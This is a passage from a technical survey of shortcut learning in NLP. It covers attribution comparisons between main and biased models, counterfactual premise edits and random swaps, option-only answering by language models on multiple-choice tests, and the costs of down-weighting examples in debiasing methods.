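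How words are removed can also change the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that a model attended to most and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then measured how often the selected tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random tokens did. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, this happened 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the result met their threshold for positive evidence.

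But these experiments are much harsher than removing one token at a time. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested the milder procedure on BERT in *Double Trouble*. Deleting one token lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 4.92 points, from 90.92%, while deleting about half the tokens lowered it by 25.74 points. They also tried filling each gap with words to which BERT assigns high probability, to keep the sentences natural. They found no evidence that this gave better attributions than plain deletion, and its attributions agreed less well with the words that people had marked as important.

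One reason is that BERT often puts the missing word back. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The replacement method therefore assigns "hot" little importance, however much the classifier relies on it. Given these results, unnatural sentences are probably not the main weakness of the comparison between BERT-base and the biased models.

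### How much two ordinary models differ

A greater concern is that two equally good models can depend on different words. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that were identical except for the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained network. For inputs on which both classifiers gave the same answer, they took the quarter of the tokens that were most important to each one. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one.

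For BERT, this ratio was between 46% and 76%, depending on the dataset and the attribution method. This means that about 63% to 86% of each model's top tokens were also among the other's. The remaining 14% to 37% differed, even though the two models were almost interchangeable. One possible cause they mention is that several words in a text often support the same answer.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar report no comparison of this kind. A natural one would be to train a second BERT-base from a different random start and compare it with the main model using the same thresholds. If 15% of the easy instances were classed as "handled differently", about half of the 32% on MNLI could be ordinary variation between models, and only the rest would be evidence about the biased model. If the share were close to zero, the original result would be much stronger.

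The figures for BERT can't serve as the missing baseline, because they come from other tasks and other attribution methods. Some of those methods were also unreliable. With the simplest gradient method, the average ratio was 68% for two trained models and 69% for a trained model and one whose top layers were random. SHAP, which estimates a word's importance by hiding different combinations of words, separated the two cases clearly, with ratios of 65% and 29%. Removing single tokens is closer to SHAP than to the gradient methods, so it may be less affected by this problem.

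*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). They disagreed most when they were different kinds of model, such as a decision tree and a linear model.

This supports the point that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. It also means that a large difference is possible even when neither model was designed to be biased. The figure is close to the one for MNLI, but this is probably a coincidence because the data, measure and threshold are all different.

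The choice of attribution method adds uncertainty. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to the same BERT model and the same film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest importance in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one gave it a value in between.

To find out which methods work, they planted special tokens that determined the label in part of the training data. BERT then classified at least 99.7% of new examples with these tokens correctly, while a model without that training got only 50%, so BERT was clearly relying on the tokens. Some popular methods still failed to rank them near the top. The comparison of main and biased models could be tested in a similar way, by planting a shortcut that both models learn and checking that their similarity is high on the examples that contain it.

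### What "different" and "similar" leave open

Even when the similarity is low, the main model may be exploiting a different bias from the biased model's, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge. BERT-base evidently relies on shortcuts for many examples, even if they are not always the same ones as the biased model's. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023), which builds a training loss on the 2021 finding, reports that ordinary BERT-base scored 84.7% on MNLI but only 62.9% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. On FEVER, it scored 85.2% on the development data and 56.5% on FEVER-Symmetric.

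Some of the differences may also arise because the biased model used no shortcut. The earlier estimate was that nearly half of a hypothesis-only model's correct answers are lucky guesses. When such a model has no useful cue, the words with the largest effects may be largely arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect them to match the main model's. The flag is wrong in these cases too, but the inference fails one step earlier, at the claim that the biased model used a shortcut.

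A high similarity is just as ambiguous when the answer depends on the shortcut word, as it does on "never" in the earlier pair. Suppose "never" is still the only word that affects the biased model's prediction, with an effect of 3.0, and the main model's effects are 3.0 for "never" and 1.0 for each "worked". The similarity is then 0.90, although the main model also uses both verbs. Some of the 68% of MNLI instances that count as similar could therefore be pairs that the main model solves properly.

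So the share of "different" instances can be higher or lower than the share of wrong flags. It includes examples where the main model uses another shortcut, and it misses examples where the main model uses the shortcut word correctly. A more direct test is to edit the input and check whether the main model's answer follows the shortcut.

### From finished models to training weights

Debiasing methods assign weights to training examples, but all of these measurements come from validation examples. This avoids confusing a shortcut with a memorised label, but the shares could be different in the training data. On FEVER, the labels are certainly distributed very differently:

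| Label | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Not enough information | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Refuted | 17.2% | 43.4% |

The two models agree most often on refuted claims, which are much rarer in the training data. If the rate of disagreement for each label stayed the same, the overall share of examples the models handle differently would probably be higher in the training data than 30.0% or 49.5%. MNLI's labels are nearly balanced in both sets, so this is hardly a problem there.

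The researchers also examined the main model after it was fully trained, whereas the weights act during training. Utama and colleagues found that BERT can depend almost entirely on an easy shortcut early in training. The main model might therefore have used only "never" in its first thousand steps and learned to compare it with "worked" later. An attribution vector from the end of training can't show whether a lower weight would have been useful at the start.

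Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting the flagged examples is "an unnecessary waste of training data". They infer this from the attribution vectors rather than from training a main model with and without those examples. The inference is plausible because their main model learned to use the wider evidence while training on every flagged example at full weight.

But the two models can handle an example differently even when the main model has little to learn from it. In the earlier calculation, when both models gave the true label a probability of 0.9, even ordinary training changed the main model only slightly. Reducing the weight of such an example late in training would do very little harm. It would do more harm if the main model had not yet learned to solve the example, but the easy instances by definition include no such examples.

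## Changing the input to see whether the main model follows the shortcut

An attribution vector describes how a model reacts to small changes in one input, and someone then has to interpret the numbers. A more direct test is to keep the part of the input that carries the shortcut, rewrite the rest so that the true label changes, and see whether the prediction changes. For the "never" pair, we can keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one about a person who has not had a job in their life, which makes the true label entailment. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone will still predict contradiction, because the hypothesis is unchanged.

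This test needs no similarity threshold and leaves no gaps in the sentences. It also works when the label depends on the shortcut word. Both versions contain "never", so a model that uses only that word gets one wrong, while a model that combines it correctly with the premise gets both right.

If the prediction changes to the new label, the premise must have influenced it. An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed the shortcut or processed the new premise incorrectly.

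### Rewriting the premise by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this test on examples much like those a debiasing method would flag. They trained one RoBERTa model on full SNLI pairs, with 91% accuracy, and another on the hypotheses alone, with 70%. They then chose test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand.

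In one pair, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. The full-input model, which had no further training, gave the new label this often:

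| Original label | New label | Accuracy on the edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

Another 300 examples come from δ-SNLI, an extension of SNLI in which the model reads a premise, a hypothesis and an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the update "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the update and rewrote the hypothesis. The full-input model got 76% right when the rewrite changed the update's effect from weakening the hypothesis to strengthening it, and 75% when it did the reverse.

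A model that ignored the rewritten part would repeat its earlier answers. Those that had been correct would now be wrong, so the model would score close to zero on these examples. RoBERTa clearly did not ignore the rewritten part on most of them. The bag-of-words model, which saw the full input, scored only 16% on the edited SNLI pairs and 24.3% on the edited δ-SNLI examples. Those scores are low partly because its earlier successes were among the criteria for selecting the examples, but they still show that the edits did not introduce new words that gave away the new labels.

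The edited pairs were also somewhat ambiguous for people. One author wrote the edits and another labelled them without seeing the original or intended labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on δ-SNLI. With balanced labels, this means they agreed on about 85% and 88% of the examples. Some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous pairs. But the published accuracies are the best of five training runs, so a typical run would do a little worse.

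The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where the model got only about 21 of the 50 pairs right and often kept predicting neutral. It may be following a shortcut, since some words in SNLI hypotheses are signs of a neutral label. But entailment also requires the new premise to support every detail of the hypothesis, so a model that misses one detail will keep predicting neutral. We can't tell from these edits which explanation is right.

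### Swapping in a random premise

Editing by hand is slow, and it limited Srikanth and Rudinger to one main architecture and two related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. For each example, they keep one part of the input and replace the other with the corresponding part of a random example. A hypothesis about men being shuffled around might follow the premise "The dog barked." The two sentences are unrelated, so the label should be neutral.

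The procedure for NLI is:

1. Run the main model on the original pairs and keep those for which it predicts entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with a random one, five times.
3. Count how often the prediction changes.

They call this share the model's attentiveness. The measure has to exclude pairs for which the model originally predicts neutral, because neutral would still be the right answer after the swap.

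The test assumes that the randomly swapped part is unrelated to the rest of the example. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples from each of their ten datasets, and the label should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. They had to drop SNLI, where neutral was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs. Many of its image captions mention a man or a woman, and SNLI's convention is to assume that both sentences describe the same person if possible. A caption about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts one about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag.

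The results for up to twelve fine-tuned text models per dataset show how much depends on the training data:

| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest label | Models given part of the input | Predictions changed by full-input models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.4% | 56.4% to 61.7% | 46.9% to 81.8% |
| WANLI (inference) | 48.3% | 49.0% to 55.7% | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| Quora question pairs | 63.2% | 74.3% to 78.8% | 97.1% to 99.9% |
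| PAWS (paraphrases) | 55.8% | 53.9% to 58.6% | 78.7% to 100% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 33.4% | 93.5% to 98.5% | 97.6% to 99.5% |

MNLI and WANLI pose the same task with the same three labels. Models trained on WANLI almost always changed their answer when the premise became irrelevant, while models trained on MNLI often did not. Among the MNLI models, T5-1.1-base changed its answers least often, but it had barely learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone. BERT-large got 86.3% of MNLI right and still changed only 64.3% of its predictions.

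On MNLI, the large version was more accurate than the base version in five of the six model families but less attentive, meaning it changed its answer less often. For example, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.3%, while its attentiveness fell from 78.8% to 68.6%.

On SQuAD2.0, where the model looks for the answer to a question in a passage, partial-input models score extremely high, yet full-input models nearly always detected when the passage was wrong. These results come from different set-ups, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that full-input models don't use an available shortcut. To train the question-only models, Elazar and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, where it may be easy to spot. In the swap test, the unrelated passage normally contains no answer. The Quora data gives clearer evidence of this. A model that sees only one of the two questions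 does about 11 to 16 points better than guessing, but the full-input models changed at least 97% of their "duplicate" predictions when one question was replaced.

In PAWS, by contrast, the label can hardly be predicted from one sentence alone, yet RoBERTa-large kept predicting "paraphrase" for 21% of the unrelated pairs. The PAWS training pairs have nearly the same words in a different order, so the model had probably never seen two unrelated sentences. A model can therefore keep its answer because the input is unfamiliar, even if it isn't following a shortcut. Unfamiliar inputs may also explain some MNLI failures, since crowd workers wrote every MNLI hypothesis while looking at its premise.

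### Shortcuts and changes that the swap test misreads

Excluding neutral predictions leaves out every shortcut that leads to neutral, which is where RoBERTa did worst on the hand-edited pairs. The test also misses reliance on word overlap. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that predicts entailment from overlap will stop doing so after the swap. It will pass the test and still fail on HANS, as Elazar and colleagues point out. Word overlap could also explain the near-perfect results on the Quora pairs, because a model could detect most unrelated questions by counting shared words.

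This also complicates their remedy, which was to add randomly matched pairs, labelled neutral, to the MNLI training data. For T5-large, attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%. The model had certainly learned to recognise unrelated sentences, but it is less clear whether it now made more use of related premises, since low word overlap would be enough to identify most of the added pairs.

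A prediction can also change for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence of each question instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result is not good evidence of gender bias. The researchers recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one of similar length.

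Neither of the NLI studies reports such a comparison. The comparison matters more for the random swaps, where any change of answer counts as attentive, than for the hand-edited pairs, where the model must give one particular new label. Harmless instability of around 15% could not explain most of the changes on MNLI, but it could make the models look somewhat more attentive than they are.

### A shortcut as the default answer

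The two studies seem to disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models trained on data full of shortcuts still learn to use the context. Elazar and colleagues conclude that whether a model learns to do so depends on the data and the model, and that MNLI models often don't.

Two studies reached different conclusions from similar results. When Srikanth and Rudinger changed the input so that the correct label went from entailment or contradiction to neutral, RoBERTa-base's prediction changed to match in 77% of cases. When Elazar and colleagues used random premises to make the same change on MNLI, RoBERTa-base changed its answer 73.4% of the time. The first result looks good compared with the near-zero score of a model that ignores the premise, and the second looks poor compared with the 100% expected of a careful reader. Srikanth and Rudinger say that models overcome the shortcuts in many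 cases but not all.

The same model could also do well on informative edits and badly on random premises if it uses the shortcut as a default answer that strong evidence in the premise can override. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds up the evidence for contradiction and answers contradiction if the total is above 1, entailment if it is below −1, and neutral in between. The hypothesis is "He has never worked."

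| Premise | Evidence from the premise | Evidence from "never" | Total | Answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He worked for years." | 3 | 2 | 5 | contradiction | contradiction |
| "He has not had a job in his life." | −4 | 2 | −2 | entailment | entailment |
| "The dog barked." | 0 | 2 | 2 | contradiction | neutral |

This model passes the hand-edited test because its answer changes with the premise between the first and second rows. It fails the random-swap test in the third row, where "never" is the only remaining clue to the answer.

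*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) provides some evidence that real models behave like this. It pairs SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises and compares accuracy on hypotheses with and without known shortcuts. A RoBERTa model was 23.3 points more accurate on the hypotheses with shortcuts, so it relied heavily on the hypothesis when the premise was uninformative. Srikanth and Rudinger found that informative premises usually override shortcuts in the hypothesis for the same dataset and model family.

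For a model of this kind, it is hard to say whether a flagged example is biased in sense (c), meaning that the main model answers it from the shortcut. In the first row of the table, the evidence from "never" and the evidence from the premise are each enough for the model to answer contradiction. A changed answer after an edit shows that the premise can matter, but it doesn't show that the original answer needed it.

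High accuracy from a partial-input model therefore shows that the dataset contains a shortcut. The main model may or may not use it, depending on the data, the model and the individual example. This fits the finding that the main and biased models relied on different words in 30% to 50% of the easy instances. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they give reason to suspect that a model ignores the context but can't confirm it.

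The prompt can also affect how often a model changes its predictions after a random swap. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MNLI without fine-tuning. With no worked examples in the prompt, it changed 92.9% of its non-neutral predictions after a swap, and its accuracy on the ordinary pairs was 53.7%. With nine worked examples, accuracy rose to 77.4%, but the share of non-neutral predictions that changed fell to 62.0%.

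### Language models that answer without the question

Researchers now use multiple-choice exams to run similar tests on language models. The model sees the answer options without the question, so the options take the place of the hypothesis. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 11 of them, the model did better with the options alone than a rule that always picks the most common answer position.

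Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, then tested whether models ignore the question even when they are given it. They kept the options the same and changed the question. In one pair, the answer to the first question is "the sun" and the answer to the second is "the rain", and both questions offer these two options. A model that looks only at the options must give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly half of these questions right.

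To avoid writing new questions, they searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer also appeared, in the same or similar words, among the other's wrong options. This produced 820 questions. Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the original data. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt.

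Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model ranked where it did mainly because of shortcuts in the options. This follows, because a model that relied on them unusually heavily would have dropped in the ranking. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve models relied on them to a similar degree, so the test is better evidence about leaderboards than about how a model answers any one question.

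### Shallow cues or inference from the options

A model can pick the right option for good reasons even without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) had 12 language models write out their reasoning before they answered. Given only the options, all of them did better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

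They sorted 180 of these reasoning traces by strategy, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones. Some traces used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the traces involved recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements or trying to guess the missing question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers on ARC, but the same analysis of MMLU, a set of mostly college-level questions, showed no such link.

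When a trace on ARC included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the correct answers but only 9% of the wrong ones. This could mean that models often succeed by working out the question and then answering it, or that they first pick an option for some other reason and then write a question to fit it. A question written to fit the right option would resemble the real question more closely than one written to fit a wrong option, so the gap doesn't show which came first.

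The traces passed three checks. Models mostly gave the same answers with reasoning as without it. GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from a trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted oddities, such as a duplicated option, models either mentioned them or changed their answer. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence, which seems right, since none of these checks shows that the written reasoning caused the answer.

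One example in the paper comes closer to showing that the shortcut caused the prediction. The question is which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but is found in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle, so its prediction followed the shortcut rather than the correct answer.

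*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to flag test questions. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if language models answer correctly from the options alone and guess the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this rule reduces the share of flagged questions from 83% to 6%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a text, 31% are still flagged.

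The rule is more careful than flagging every correct answer, but it has the same problem as the reasoning traces. The prompt asks for an answer first and a guess at the question afterwards, so a model that used a shallow cue could still produce a matching question. Models may also recognise some sets of options from training, since the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. The true share of questions with shortcuts could therefore be well above 6%.

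### Flags that don't carry over to a stronger model

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, checked whether one model's flags hold for another, using 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right in at least five of those orders. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku got 20.4% right from the options alone, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right.

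These raw scores can mislead because some models choose one answer position too often. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the remaining questions, apparently better than chance, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracts the score each model would get just from how often it chooses each letter. After this correction, the advantage is 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 for Llama.

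Haiku's successes were informative about other models. On a sample of the questions Haiku had answered correctly from the options alone, eleven of twelve other models also got between 51.8% and 78.9% right from the options alone. Haiku's failures were much less informative, because a stronger model may be able to answer from the options when a weaker one can't. Partial-input models have the same limitation when they miss a shortcut spread over two sentences.

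The stronger models draw at least partly on legal knowledge. In one question about what a child under 14 may do independently, the right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option says "various everyday transactions", and someone who knows the civil code could reject it without reading the question because the law doesn't use that wording. Simple quotation of the law doesn't explain the results, since searching the full text of Ukrainian legislation for the options found the right answer to only 12.8% of the questions. Ovcharov also found no sign that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on questions they seemed to have memorised.

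The format of the options also matters. In LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, the multiple-choice options Ovcharov tested are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question. Without the question, these options gave GPT-5.6 no useful information, and it got 22.8% right.

On 400 of the filtered Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% from the options alone and 95.8% when it also had the question. It must have used the question for at least 43% of the 400, because it got those right only when it had the question. For the rest of its correct answers, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it used the question or recognised the right option without it.

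## Measuring what down-weighting costs

Amirkhani and Pilehvar called down-weighting a waste of training data but did not measure the harm, which can take three forms. Down-weighting may leave the main model with too few examples. It may remove evidence about the real task, such as pairs in which "never worked" contradicts "worked". It may also lower accuracy on ordinary test data, even when the model has lost only the shortcut.

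### How many examples the weights leave

Unequal weights make a dataset smaller in effect. Suppose we average independent, equally noisy measurements, each with variance σ², and give measurement *i* the weight wᵢ. The variance of this weighted average is σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while the variance of a plain average of *m* measurements is σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

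*m* = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

In the earlier example, a word appears in 80 contradictions and 20 other pairs, and inverse weighting gives each contradiction a weight of 1.25 and each other pair a weight of 10. The weights add up to 300 and their squares to 2,125, so *m* is 300² / 2,125, or about 42. The 100 examples carry the statistical weight of about 42. The other rules give:

| Rule | Effective number of examples out of 100 |
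|---|---|
| No weighting | 100 |
| 1 − b(y) | 60 |
| Mistakes counted 6 times | 50 |
| 1 / b(y) | 42 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 28 |
| Deleting correct predictions | 20 |

For large networks, effective sample size predicts accuracy poorly. *Just Train Twice* counts about 257 Waterbirds images 100 times each and the other 4,538 once, so the effective sample size is only 355. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 14 points.

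One reason is that the formula treats examples as interchangeable, whereas some teach a network much more than others. A large network can also fit nearly every training example, including those with small weights. Once the loss is close to zero everywhere, the weights have little further effect. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) cites work on this problem by Sagawa and others, who recommend removing examples from the majority groups instead of giving the minority groups more weight.

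Large datasets also contain a lot of repetition. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on a random third of MNLI, and its accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. On WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Le Bras and colleagues kept a random 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 pairs, and BERT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.6%. A debiasing method could therefore discard more than half of MNLI's effective sample with almost no drop in accuracy, provided that the reduction was spread evenly across all kinds of example.

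### Evidence lost along with the shortcut

The loss does not fall evenly. An experiment by He and colleagues helps distinguish a shortage of examples from a loss of particular evidence. They put a label word, such as "contradiction", in front of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, this word matched the true label in a chosen share of the examples and was random in the rest. In the test data it was always random. When the share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points compared with training on unaltered data. Models trained with a product of experts and a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about 5.

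Deleting exactly the examples in which the added word revealed the label worked better still. Accuracy then fell only when the share was high, because few examples remained. The product of experts did worse than this ideal deletion even when there were plenty of examples. He and colleagues explain that the hypothesis-only model had also learned legitimate features, which the main model then could not fully learn.

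On real data nobody can delete so precisely. When He and colleagues removed every MNLI pair that a biased model got right, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 84.5% to the values in the fourth column:

| Biased model | Its accuracy on MNLI | Training pairs left (estimate) | BERT after deletion | BERT with a product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 52.5% | 187,000 | 65.5% | 84.3% |
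| Bag of words | 66.1% | 133,000 | 54.9% | 82.1% |
| Hand-made features | 65.4% | 136,000 | 51.7% | 81.7% |

The estimates assume that each biased model does as well on the training pairs as on the development pairs. Even the smallest set of remaining examples is about a third of MNLI, and RoBERTa-large did almost as well when trained on a random third as on the full dataset. BERT is a weaker model, but having fewer examples can hardly explain its losses of 19 to 33 points.

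Lost evidence is only part of the explanation. The biased model's answer is wrong in every remaining pair, so the main model can learn to avoid that answer. After training without the pairs that the bag-of-words model got right, two older networks got 26.8% and 27.1% of MNLI right. That is less than the third expected from guessing, and a lack of data alone would not push accuracy below chance.

The product of experts gives better evidence of what the main model loses, because it keeps all the pairs. With the bag-of-words biased model, BERT lost 2.4 points on MNLI. One of the older networks, which compares words in the two sentences but ignores their order, lost 15.9 points, from 72.2% to 56.3%. He and colleagues point out that this network is essentially a bag-of-words model itself, so the biased model had already accounted for most of what the network could learn. The loss from down-weighting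 therefore depends on how much the main model can do that the biased model cannot.

### Accuracy on ordinary test data

Jeon and colleagues compare several debiasing methods on three tasks, each with an ordinary test set and a challenge set. The table gives the percentage accuracy with BERT-base as the main model. The weights in the second and third rows come from the biased model that Utama and colleagues trained on a small sample, and those in the fourth row come from Sanh and colleagues' small network.

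| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Reweighting, small sample | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Product of experts, small sample | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
| Product of experts, small network | 83.3 | 67.9 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 |

Reweighting lowered the MNLI score by 2.2 points and raised the HANS score by 7.3. It lowered the score on the Quora question pairs by 5.8 points and raised the PAWS score by 23.9. Confidence regularisation, which uses the same biased model without down-weighting examples, kept MNLI accuracy at 84.3% and reached 67.1% on HANS, so a gain on HANS doesn't require a two-point loss on MNLI.

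On FEVER, reweighting raised accuracy on both test sets. One possible reason is that refuted claims are much rarer in FEVER's training data than in its validation data. The validation data is therefore not strictly in-distribution, and a model that relies less on patterns in the training labels could do better on it.

Total accuracy on a challenge set can also hide losses on one class that partly offset gains on another. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) describes a model trained with a product of experts on the Quora pairs and some of the similarly worded pairs in PAWS. It got 93% of the non-duplicates right, but its accuracy on the duplicates fell by up to 40%.

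### Accuracy that the shortcut earned

A drop in accuracy on ordinary test data does not by itself prove that down-weighting wasted useful examples, because the shortcut works on that data. Suppose 100 test pairs contain a negation and 80 of them are contradictions. Two models can each label 70 pairs correctly by comparing the sentences, but not the other 30, which have the same mix of labels. One model answers contradiction for all 30 and gets 24 right, for a total of 94. The other guesses evenly among the three labels and gets 10 right, for a total of 80.

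If the negation instead pointed to the wrong label in all 100 pairs, the totals would be 70 and 80. Someone comparing the two models would see a loss of 14 points on ordinary data and a gain of 10 on the challenge set. Debiasing papers usually report this pattern, but here the two models understand the sentences equally well.

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), Lyu, Li and colleagues argue that real debiasing methods work in roughly this way. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal representation whether an MNLI pair contained a given shortcut. For word overlap, the classifier was right 88.8% of the time with ordinary BERT and 90.4% to 93.3% with three kinds of debiased model. For negation words, it was right 85.4% of the time with ordinary BERT and 86.7% to 89.2% with the debiased models. The debiased models evidently still represented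 the shortcuts. Lyu and colleagues conclude that these methods change the probability of each label given the shortcut, and that this is why ordinary accuracy falls.

The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The differences are small, and on a second dataset two of the three debiased models scored slightly lower than ordinary BERT for word overlap. A representation can also contain a feature that the model never uses. For negation, a good model has to keep the feature to compare "worked" with "never worked".

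### Removing the same number at random

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by training the same main model separately on all the data, on the data without the flagged examples, and on the data without an equal number of random examples. Since the two reduced datasets are the same size, any difference in results between them would come from which examples were removed.

However, random removal leaves the link between shortcut and label unchanged, while removing the flagged examples weakens or reverses it. A stricter control would draw the random examples from the same combinations of label and shortcut as the flagged ones, much like the group swaps in *Just Train Twice*. It would also use test data in which the shortcut does not predict the label, so that neither model could gain accuracy by using the shortcut.

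*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) applies the basic control to the related problem of finding wrong labels. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by −1.7 to +1.8 points. The choice of examples clearly mattered there, but a correctly labelled pair with "never" may not do the kind of harm that a wrong label does.

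Le Bras and colleagues ran the basic control for shortcuts with a filter named AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Train a strong model on a small part of the data and use it to turn the remaining examples into lists of features.
2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these tests in which the classifiers got it right.
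4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and repeat.

This filtering comes close to deleting the examples a biased model gets right. The filter kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 pairs and, in a separate experiment, 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The HANS columns below cover only the non-entailment pairs for each of the three assumptions that HANS tests. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

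| Training data | HANS, same words | HANS, unbroken run of words | HANS, complete phrase | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Random subset | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% | 8.5% |
| Filtered subset of the same size | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% | 10.4% |

The filtered data was better than random data of the same size in every column, and on HANS it was also better than the full dataset. But a model that had become more willing to answer "non-entailment" would show the same gain on HANS, as BERT did after He and colleagues deleted examples. Other language tests gave mixed results. On pairs that require world knowledge, the random subset did best, with 56.4% against the filtered subset's 53.9%.

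Using 40% of the images lowered performance on ImageNet-A by 12 points. Selecting those images by filtering recovered only about 2 of those points.

Le Bras and colleagues also report that accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering. They filtered the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so the drop doesn't measure how much accuracy the main model lost from filtering its training data. People were also less accurate on the filtered pairs, at 77.8% compared with 88.1%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

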